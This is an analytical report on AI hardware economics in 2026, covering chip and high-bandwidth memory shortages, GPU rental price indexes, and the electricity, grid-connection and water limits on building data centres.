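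But most of the growth in research computing has come from bigger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for only a factor of about 1.4 a year, or 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Even if algorithmic progress came entirely from this growth, which is an extreme assumption, hardware would be responsible for only 22% of the algorithmic share. That would add 15 percentage points to its 24% of the GPQA-Diamond price fall, for a total of 39%, and companies' spending on research would explain more than that.

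## Whether chip and memory shortages will keep hardware expensive

Better chips account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the recent fall in AI prices, but a long chip shortage would probably also slow the research that accounts for much of the rest. The prices of GPU rental, memory and servers all rose in 2026, which is the sceptics' best evidence yet against Premise 1. By early December some GPU rents were falling again, but server prices were still rising.

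### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon joined together, and four companies make nearly all the important ones. TSMC prints transistors on a wafer using its most advanced processes, called 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, and cuts the wafer into processor dies, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the dies and the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

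Epoch AI assumes a lag of about 12 weeks between processing a wafer and selling the chip, and about eight weeks for packaging and memory. With spare capacity, chip companies could raise output within a few months. But advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been scarce since 2023, and adding capacity requires new factories and production lines, which can take years to build.

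The main bottleneck in making AI chips has moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share of it fell to 80–85%. By then memory had run short, and in the second half of 2025 the same companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

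Processor wafers have been less of a problem. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs instead of waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI expects this to get harder as Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, move to the 3-nanometre process.

### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimated what the four designers spent on each kind of component, from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025:

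| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts, such as the substrate and power delivery | 15% | 10% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Total spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The shares are uncertain because companies rarely disclose what they pay for a part. But even if every estimate were wrong in the direction that overstates memory's share, memory would still have made up 54% of the total in late 2025.

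Memory's share has risen because designers now put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, for example, compared with 141 in the older H200. The data on memory's share end just before the large memory price increases of 2026, so the share may well be higher now.

Nvidia charges far more for a chip than these production costs. Its gross margin is 75%, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), so production costs are about a quarter of its prices. If HBM is 63% of that quarter, it makes up about 16% of what a customer pays for the chip. If the price of HBM doubles and Nvidia adds only the extra cost to its price, the chip gets 16% more expensive. If Nvidia instead keeps its 75% margin, the chip gets 63% more expensive.

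Both figures are rough, because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells and the 63% is an average across four companies. Still, they suggest that how a memory shortage affects customers depends at least as much on Nvidia's pricing as on the memory makers' pricing.

### How prices turned in 2026

Before 2026, GPU rental prices had been falling for more than two years. In the first half of 2023, customers paid $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract. By October 2025 they paid $1.45 to $1.95, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Most people in the industry expected the newer Blackwell chips to push H100 prices down further.

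SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand had jumped, mostly from coding agents, image and video generators, and open-weight models. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

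Memory prices made this worse indirectly. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM were about four and five times their level a year earlier. Companies that assemble AI servers raised their prices by much more than the added cost of memory. Some data-centre operators then postponed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable, so fewer chips came onto the rental market just as more customers wanted them.

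Short-term rents for the newer B200 rose even faster. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April on an index published by Ornn, a company that tracks GPU prices. The price reached $6.11 on 30 May and then fell. By late June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would return to that peak, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026).

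Server prices kept rising after rents peaked on Ornn's index. In August, companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle told these customers that many systems with Nvidia chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory costs. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that some server makers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. Financial firms paid anyway because they considered the computing worth it. Even the H100, a chip from 2022, has kept its price. Sellers ask about $40,555 per GPU for new H100 servers, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, compared with roughly $34,000 for the chip alone when it came out.

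In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt data centre, servers make up 60% of the yearly cost. A 15% increase in server prices would add 9% to the yearly cost of a new site, and a 45% increase would add 27%. If chip performance per dollar otherwise grows 49% a year, the 15% price increase would cancel about four months of progress and the 45% increase about eleven.

In the last weeks of November, the rental market seemed to turn again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 (presumably per chip-hour), and Anthropic returned some chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the spring, renters had sublet parts of their clusters because other companies were desperate for chips. By December, brokers said that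 some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

### Why rental indexes disagree

Different indexes can give very different rental prices for the same chip. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' composite index put the B200 at $3.68 an hour, about a quarter less than Ornn's figure for late April. That spring some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, where the company sells spare capacity at short notice.

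One reason is that advertised prices can stay flat during a shortage. Providers of on-demand chips, which customers can rent by the hour without a contract, usually keep the same price for months. When demand rises, the chips sell out. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 combines several kinds of price and gives the most weight to those of the big cloud companies. It was $2.81 in December 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by February and the price of one-year contracts had risen by over a third.

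Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In October, an index of completed H100 rentals was more than a fifth lower than the median advertised price in a sample of 36 listings, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median advertised price for all chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise comes from the addition of better chips, such as the B300, that did not exist in October 2024.

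| Source | Kind of price | Date (2026) | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | One-year contracts | April | $2.10–2.70 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | Composite index | March (H100), April (B200) | $2.80 | $3.68 |
| Ornn, quoted by Tunguz | Short-term rentals | Late April | – | $4.95 |
| EconoTimes | Completed rentals | Mid-October | $2.74 | – |
| EconoTimes | Advertised prices | Mid-October | $3.53 | – |
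| Sarı | Advertised prices for a group of chips | November | $1.60 (chips from 2020–2023) | $5.45 (chips from 2024 on) |

Contract prices are the most useful for judging whether AI is getting more expensive to run, because most rentals by value are under contracts of six months or longer. Short-term prices react sooner but exaggerate the swings.

Contract length affects the price more than any of these differences. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on recent three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At about 480 GPUs per megawatt, that is roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour on three-to-six-month contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 on five-year contracts.

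### Why the shortage may pass

The price gap between short and long contracts is evidence that the market expects rents to fall. An owner who expected customers to keep paying $9.50 an hour until 2031 would be unlikely to accept less than half that for five years. Part of the gap has other causes. Lenders offer better terms to owners with long contracts, the deals cover different chips, and some of the long contracts may have been signed before the worst of the shortage. But the gap seems too large to be explained by these causes alone.

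Figures from Silicon Data, another company that tracks rents, fit the same pattern. Between May and November 2026, short-term B200 rents rose 28%, while 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%, as reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If both kinds of contract had cost the same per hour in May, a 22% rise for the first year and 14% over two years would imply a rise of only 6% for the second year. (Silicon Data's short-term figure is hard to square with Ornn's peak in late May, which is another reason not to rely on a single index.)

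Earlier shortages also ended. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025. The packaging shortage eased within about a year once TSMC had expanded. Memory makers in particular have a long history of overbuilding during booms. In the most recent slump, in 2022 and 2023, DRAM prices fell so far that SK Hynix, Samsung's chip business and Micron lost money.

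Current profits give companies a strong reason to build. In October Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and assumed that it earns $40 billion a year. At that rate an owner would recover the purchase price in about 15 months, before running costs. Cape Fear Advisors found that Huang's revenue figure matches only the price of very short contracts, so most owners will take longer. Even so, short-term rents are more than four times the cost in Epoch AI's model, which is roughly $2.00 per chip-hour, and such a large margin should attract new supply.

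Nvidia's margin could shrink too. A chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% gross margin, $71 at 65% and $50 at 50%. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing their own chips, partly to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Google's TPUs are far cheaper in Epoch AI's data, largely because Epoch AI counts them at procurement cost. Customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's profit.

Competition will probably take a while to reduce prices because rival chips need the same scarce parts as Nvidia's. Google and Amazon rely on TSMC for packaging and on the three memory makers for HBM. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM consumption grew from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. Fortune reported that any opening for Nvidia's competitors will probably depend on whether they can secure enough memory.

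### Why it may last

A few companies control each step of production, and they can't expand quickly. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that print the finest circuits. These offers suggest that the customers can't get the memory elsewhere.

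Memory makers that lost money in 2023 may also prefer to expand cautiously and benefit from high prices for longer. That would delay a glut, but offers of outside finance make caution harder to justify because customers would bear some of the risk.

Once the industry removes one bottleneck, another may limit production. When TSMC expanded its packaging, memory became the limit, and if memory makers catch up, 3-nanometre wafers could be next. AI companies can outbid phone makers for those wafers, but that raises the price for everyone. A single set of new factories may well not end the shortage. However, these bottlenecks mainly limit how fast supply grows, and each expansion still lets the industry make more chips than before.

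Large buyers also keep new capacity off the open market by reserving it years ahead. AI laboratories sign four- or five-year contracts for at least 50 megawatts, and 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GB300 chips. Some companies have renewed contracts for H100s through 2028. Smaller customers then compete for what is left, so one-year rents can rise sharply even when the total number of chips is growing fast. As prices rise, cloud companies order more hardware before it gets more expensive, and those orders push prices up further.

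But reserved capacity can quickly return to the market when buyers change their minds. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The start-ups now trying to sublet capacity had reserved more than they needed. If many companies ordered early because they feared a shortage, some of the demand in the spring figures may disappear once chips are easy to get.

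The last argument is that customers will buy whatever the factories produce. In the spring, SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers stopped renting, and it expected further increases. The firm benefits from an active market because it sells data on rents and helps to arrange rentals. Its figure also applies to enthusiastic users, including its own staff. The price depends on the customers who barely break even, and they will leave long before rents have risen fivefold.

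On balance, the evidence suggests that the memory shortage will last through 2027 and that the shortage of rented chips will end sooner. Rents can fall within weeks when companies release chips they don't need, whereas memory prices depend on how much factories can produce. The shortages will most likely delay the fall in hardware costs. At the end of 2025, a GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100. If the GB300's price then rose by 45% while the H100's stayed the same, the GB300 would still offer about 1.6 times as much. Customers who stay on old chips are worse off, because the rent for an H100 has risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour and the chip does no more work unless its software improves.

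### Export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips and memory to China, so Chinese companies face a shortage that new factories elsewhere won't necessarily relieve. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new controls blocked those sales. Epoch AI found that about 38% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four big US chip designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it.

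The controls probably made HBM easier to get for US companies, which soon used up the supply that China could no longer buy. The same may now happen with rented chips. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres over the internet, and Parekh expects new US curbs on that access to free up capacity for American laboratories in the short term. A fall in US chip rental prices in 2027 might therefore be partly due to Chinese companies losing access, and would not mean that AI computing had become easier to get everywhere.

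### The prices and dates to watch

Even in a normal market, competition from new chips makes old ones cheaper to rent. If new chips keep improving by 49% a year, an H100 that rented for $1.70 in October 2025 should rent for about $0.77 in October 2027. A return to $1.70 by then would still be a sign of scarcity. With that adjustment, these are reasonable tests:

| What to watch | Latest figure | Evidence of a temporary shortage | Evidence of a lasting one |
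|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 rent | $2.10–2.70 an hour, April 2026 | Under $1 by October 2027 | Still over $2 by then |
| DRAM contract prices | Four to five times the previous year's level, early 2026 | Less than half their early-2026 level by mid-2028 | Still near that level |
| Prices of Nvidia-based servers | Over 15% more from early 2027, in many cases | Server makers reverse the increase within a year | They announce further increases |
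| Rent per megawatt | About $40 million a year for 3–6 months, $9.7–18.7 million for five years | Short contracts fall towards the price of long ones | Long contracts rise towards the price of short ones |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 75% | Below 65% by the end of 2028 | Still about 75% |

The server price increase will be the first test of whether hardware stays expensive. If operators are still struggling to rent out their chips in early 2027, many will postpone new orders, and server makers may have to reverse part of the increase even before memory gets cheaper.

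## Electricity and water as limits

A new data centre also needs a large supply of electricity and a way to remove heat, which often takes water. Electricity and water are cheap compared with chips, so a higher price for either hardly changes the cost of an AI answer. Getting enough of them in a particular place by a particular date is much harder than paying for them.

### The price of electricity

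Electricity makes up 7% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt data centre, so doubling the electricity price from 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only 7% to the total. The price would have to reach about 72 cents, more than eight times as much, for electricity to cost as much per year as the servers.

Differences in electricity prices between countries matter little for the same reason. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the average industrial price at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the US and 6 cents in China. A US site that paid a third less for electricity would save only about 2% of its yearly cost. For a 400-megawatt site over three years, ChinaTalk estimates an electricity bill of just under $600 million in the US and about $350 million in China. The Nvidia racks for the US site cost $5.6 billion.

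The war in the Middle East disrupted natural gas markets in 2026 and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). A 50% rise in a data centre's electricity price would increase its total cost by about 3.5%, as would a 6% rise in server prices. Some server makers raised their prices by up to 45% in 2026.

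### Whether AI can become as cheap as electricity

Epoch AI's model can also be used to roughly test Altman's forecast that the cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of electricity. If automation made everything except electricity free, computing would be about 14 times cheaper, and a GB200 chip that now costs about $2.00 an hour to own and run would cost 14 cents. This saving could happen only once, but Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls almost as much in a single year.

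Robots that could build data centres could presumably build power stations too. Paying off generators and networks usually makes up 40% to 60% of a power system's cost. If that part of the electricity bill also disappeared, computing would be 24 to 36 times cheaper than it is now.

Any further fall in cost would have to come from using less energy per answer. Chips are steadily becoming more energy-efficient. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed per watt of Nvidia's best data-centre chip grew 55% a year, while a broader comparison including Google's chips gives 30% to 40%. At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes five to nine years.

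The energy efficiency of silicon chips also has a physical limit. Chips use energy to switch transistors and send signals along wires, and they lose some through current that leaks all the time. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy needed for each. Their central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. If efficiency improves by 30% to 55% a year, chips would reach that limit between about 2035 and 2043. The estimate depends on several uncertain quantities, and a different kind of hardware might exceed this limit.

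Better models save energy much faster than better chips do. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Google reported that the energy used for text prompts to Gemini fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. If chips had become 55% more efficient over that year, other improvements would still have had to cut energy use about 21-fold.

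Electricity therefore does not set a fixed minimum price for an answer. Google estimated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, which costs about 0.002 cents at Epoch AI's electricity price. A moderately complex agent task, with four to six calls to a model that reasons at length, can take around 50 watt-hours for the GPUs alone, or about 0.4 cents. If electricity were the only cost, both would be nearly free by today's standards. Altman's forecast is plausible for fully automated production, but it is little guide to prices in the next few years, when chips will still make up most of the cost.

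### How much electricity data centres will use

Low electricity prices don't help a company that can't get enough electricity. The two most useful public forecasts come from the IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory's latest estimates are in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Both forecasts cover all data centres, not only those that run AI.

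| Forecast | Recent use | Use in 2030 | Share of all electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) |

(A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours. The gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model uses about 7 TWh a year.)

Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. The IEA expects an increase of 465 TWh for the whole world between 2025 and 2030. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because both could be right only if electricity use by data centres outside the US hardly grew.

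Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the two forecasts treat shortages. Smith and colleagues calculate how much electricity planned shipments of servers and chips would use, without modelling changes in the supply of grid power. They also count every custom AI chip as running in the United States, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad. The IEA kept its forecast close to the previous year's, despite booming investment, because it expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to slow construction. The American figure is probably closer to the electricity use companies are planning for, and the IEA's is probably closer to what they will reach.

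How companies use their chips also makes a large difference. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers answering requests will run at 20% of capacity and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 21% to their forecast, whereas 15% more custom chips adds only 2%. Using chips more fully lowers the cost of each answer but draws more electricity from the grid.

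In the forecast that Smith and colleagues use for comparison, data centres account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Factories, vehicles and buildings will also need more electricity, and will compete with data centres for many of the same power stations and transformers.

Lists of proposed projects give much higher figures, but many of these projects will never be built, partly because developers often apply in several places for one project. In Britain, 140 proposed data-centre schemes could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85.

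### Queues for connections and equipment

A data centre can be built much faster than the power system that supplies it. Epoch AI puts the construction time for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. In many places, a grid connection can take five to ten years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the International Energy Agency's 2025 report, gives lead times of two to three years for electrical transformers and five years for gas turbines.

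Turbine makers are cautious about building new factories after a long period of weak orders. GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly output from 20 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 24 gigawatts by 2028 in its existing factories. Siemens Energy plans a larger increase, from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to 30 gigawatts by 2028–2030. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025, though data centres caused only part of that increase.

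Many developers want to avoid the queue by generating power on site. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power for US data centres. Satellite images suggest that about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be running worldwide by 2030, mostly in the US. It projects that on-site power would supply only 6% to 13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity.

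On-site power is also harder to run than a grid connection. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, as thousands of chips start or stop work together, and a gas turbine can't adjust that fast without batteries. Operators also need spare turbines for maintenance and breakdowns, and the IEA estimates that a site has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Since turbines are scarce, on-site power may not even be faster than waiting for the grid. Some sites combine the two, such as Stargate Abilene, which planned to start on its own gas turbines and expand with a grid connection.

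Nuclear power will take longer to help. Technology companies have arranged to buy 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, a new type designed to be built in factories. But most of these agreements are conditional, and nobody has committed the money to build the plants.

Data centres can also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data centre cuts its load sharply for 1% to 5% of the time in return for power it could not otherwise get. Even a complete shutdown for 5% of the year would waste only about $0.4 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. A company that can schedule its training runs around those hours would lose less.

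### What a delay costs

Developers go to this trouble because idle equipment is expensive. For example, a company might buy $30 billion of servers and networking, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's gigawatt site contains. At the model's yearly cost of 0.24 times the purchase price, this equipment costs $7.2 billion a year whether or not it has power. Each month of waiting costs $0.6 billion, as much as the gigawatt site's electricity for a year.

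Expensive power is worth buying if it arrives early, because leaving equipment idle costs more. If on-site generation costs three times as much as grid electricity, the site would pay an extra $1.2 billion a year. It would take six years for that extra cost to equal the cost of leaving the equipment idle for one year.

An owner who waited to order chips until the connection was certain would lose less during a delay. The building, land and substations for a gigawatt would still cost about $1.8 billion a year in the same model, and the owner would also miss the income from customers. But owners who order chips years in advance can't always postpone delivery, and chips lose value in storage. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, then after a chip has spent a year in a warehouse, new ones can do the same work for a third less.

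Delays affect customers mainly through the rental market. When a lack of power delays new sites, fewer chips are available and their owners can charge more. In the shortage of early 2026, the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 65 cents. That increase is over four times the full electricity cost of running a newer GB200 for an hour, though a lack of power was only one of several causes of the shortage.

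### Household bills

People who live near data centres worry that they will pay for the industry's electricity. A data centre can raise or lower their bills. Much of the cost of a power system is fixed, so a large, steady customer can spread the cost of existing power stations and lines over more sales. But if the system has no spare capacity, serving the new customer means running the most expensive plants and building more. A data centre may also reserve much more capacity than it uses for its first few years, leaving others to pay for lines that carry little power.

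The evidence from averages favours the industry. Kauf found no clear link across US states between growth in electricity demand and changes in real prices from 2019 to 2024. In March 2026, traders in Texas set roughly flat prices for electricity to be delivered in the years to 2030, despite the enormous queue of planned data centres. They may have doubted that most of those projects would be built.

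The strongest opposing evidence comes from PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern US, including northern Virginia, where the world's biggest cluster of data centres is located. In PJM's capacity auctions, power companies commit to having capacity available in later years, and households pay part of the cost through their bills. Prices reached the regulatory cap in successive auctions. PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, named forecasts of data-centre demand as a key cause and also criticised the auction's new design. Delays in connecting new power stations also contributed to the high prices.

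These findings are compatible because state averages can hide a local increase, and most of the period to 2024 came before the largest AI sites. Data centres have probably already raised bills in the PJM region, but the evidence for a general effect across the US is weak.

Regulators can shift much of the cost back to the data centres. Utilities or regulators in 24 states have proposed or approved rules that make large customers pay a minimum bill for up to 20 years, post a deposit, or pay a fee if they leave early. Microsoft has promised to pay for the electricity infrastructure its sites need, and several other companies have signed a federal pledge with a similar aim. But few states legally require data centres to pay the full cost. Georgia's legislature abandoned a bill that would have banned utilities from passing these costs to households.

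AI companies could afford to pay for every grid upgrade their sites need. Even if this doubled a site's electricity price, computing there would cost only 7% more. Rules that protect households from these costs would therefore make AI only slightly more expensive, and they might get new sites approved sooner.

### Water withdrawn and water consumed

People arguing about AI's water use often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site or power station takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, usually because the water evaporates. Some power stations withdraw a great deal of river water for cooling and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. A cooling tower at a data centre withdraws much less but evaporates most of it.

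Estimates of AI's water use can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether they measure withdrawal or consumption. *Making AI Less Thirsty* (Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of the subject, projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. News reports usually quoted the withdrawal figures.

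According to Epoch AI, US data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, while agriculture used 36.5 trillion, some 2,000 times as much. The farming figure probably counts water withdrawn and the data-centre figure water consumed, so the true ratio may be nearer 1,000. Generating electricity for data centres also consumes water. *Making AI Less Thirsty* gives a US average of about 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the 192 TWh that US data centres used in 2024 would have consumed about 160 billion gallons, roughly nine times their direct use the year before but still far less than farming consumes. The effect of this water use also depends on where it happens.

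### Half a litre or five drops

*Making AI Less Thirsty* is also the source of the claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water during a conversation. It estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on where and when the model ran. The US average was about 17 millilitres per answer. Google's 2025 study of Gemini reported 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt, or about five drops. Altman's figure for ChatGPT is similar, at a fifteenth of a teaspoon, or about 0.3 millilitres.

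| | GPT-3 answer, US average (*Making AI Less Thirsty*) | Median Gemini text prompt (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 Wh, before cooling | 0.24 Wh |
| Water consumed on site | 2.2 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Water consumed at power stations | 14.7 ml | Not counted (about 0.75 ml at the same US average) |
| Total | 16.9 ml | About 1.0 ml with power stations added |

The first estimate is 65 times the second. A factor of about four arises because Google left out the water used to generate its electricity. The remaining 17-fold gap comes almost entirely from a difference in electricity use. Cooling doesn't explain it, because Google's sites evaporated about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as the older study assumed.

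The older figure of 4 watt-hours for a page of text came from OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3, which used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token and ran on chips that are now several generations old. Google measured its own servers in 2025, after years of work on smaller models, better chips and fuller batches of requests. The response to its median prompt may also be shorter than a page. Both figures may be roughly right for what they describe, but the half-litre claim is badly out of date for ordinary chat.

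At the same water use per kilowatt-hour, however, the 50-watt-hour agent task would consume about a fifth of a litre, mostly at power stations. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks.

### Water at the site

Water is a tiny share of a data centre's costs. Microsoft's 400-megawatt Fairwater 1 site in Wisconsin recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop and is expected to use 2.8 million gallons a year. By ChinaTalk's figures, that would cost about $14,500 a year at the average US price. The site's electricity costs about 13,000 times as much.

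Water is a very small expense even for a site that cools by evaporation. If the gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model used as much water per kilowatt-hour as Google's data centres do, it would consume about 2 billion gallons a year. That water would cost roughly $10 million, or 0.1% of the site's yearly cost. A tenfold rise in the price of water would add about 1% to the cost of computing there.

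Two billion gallons is a lot of water for one town, more than a tenth of what all US data centres used directly in 2023. The site needs most of it in hot weather, when farms and households are also short of water. Comparing data centres' national water use with agriculture's doesn't help a community whose reservoir is low. Local authorities can refuse a permit or a water connection however much the company is willing to pay.

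Companies can avoid most of this conflict by cooling without evaporation. In one common design, a chiller moves heat from the computer halls' water to a second loop of water, some of which evaporates in a tower outside. An air-cooled chiller instead blows outdoor air over its coils, so it loses hardly any water, but it usually needs more electricity, especially on hot days.

If giving up evaporation raised the site's PUE by 0.1, it would add about $52 million a year to the electricity bill and save about $10 million of water, according to a rough calculation using Epoch AI's model. The total cost of computing would rise by only about 0.5%, which most companies would gladly pay to get a site approved a few months earlier.

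At the US average rate of water use, power stations would consume about 0.5 billion gallons to generate the extra electricity, offsetting a quarter of what the site had saved. The share would be far lower with wind or solar power.

### Local opposition and bans

The main reasons people object to data centres include electricity bills, water, pollution and the size of the sites. Most large projects are near places where people live. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

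Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns. The total includes delays that may have lasted only a few months, so it overstates how much construction the campaigns prevented.

By late 2026, campaigners and officials were trying to halt, pause or ban data-centre construction in parts of the US. Companies still planned to start $160 billion of projects in the last quarter, according to a notice published with Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Some of these projects will start late, but the plans suggest that local bans have not yet reduced national construction much.

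Limits on new sites can also have good technical reasons. When data centres in the Canadian province of Alberta asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts to keep the supply reliable. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of similar constraints and later reopened applications for limited capacity. Meanwhile, neighbouring Malaysia became the fastest-growing market in South-East Asia.

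Singapore's experience is probably typical of local bans. Distance adds so little to response times that most AI work can move to another region without users noticing. Some work has to stay nearby, for instance because a law requires companies to keep data in the country.

### Price, speed and location

Electricity limits AI mainly by slowing its growth. The price of electricity could double without much effect on the price of an answer, but a data centre that has to wait three years for a connection can't serve anyone until it gets one. These delays matter less when other inputs are scarce too. Analysts estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until the end of 2027, which is close to what the IEA expects data centres to add. Until then, more power stations alone would not let companies run many more chips. If memory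 supply catches up before power supply does, power will become the tighter limit.

The shortage of power also affects where companies build. Epoch AI estimated that US AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Most countries could host a few large sites but not an industry on the American scale. Within the US, companies favour places such as Texas, which have plenty of gas and fewer rules.

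Water has almost no effect on the price of AI and little on its overall growth, because companies can cool data centres without evaporating water if they spend slightly more on electricity. It mostly affects where companies build data centres and how they design them. Local bans on data centres also mostly move construction elsewhere, but they would start to slow the industry if many regions with spare power adopted them at once. Companies would then have to build where they would wait longest for power, and the delay would matter far more than what they paid for electricity or water.

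## Whether AI companies' prices cover their costs

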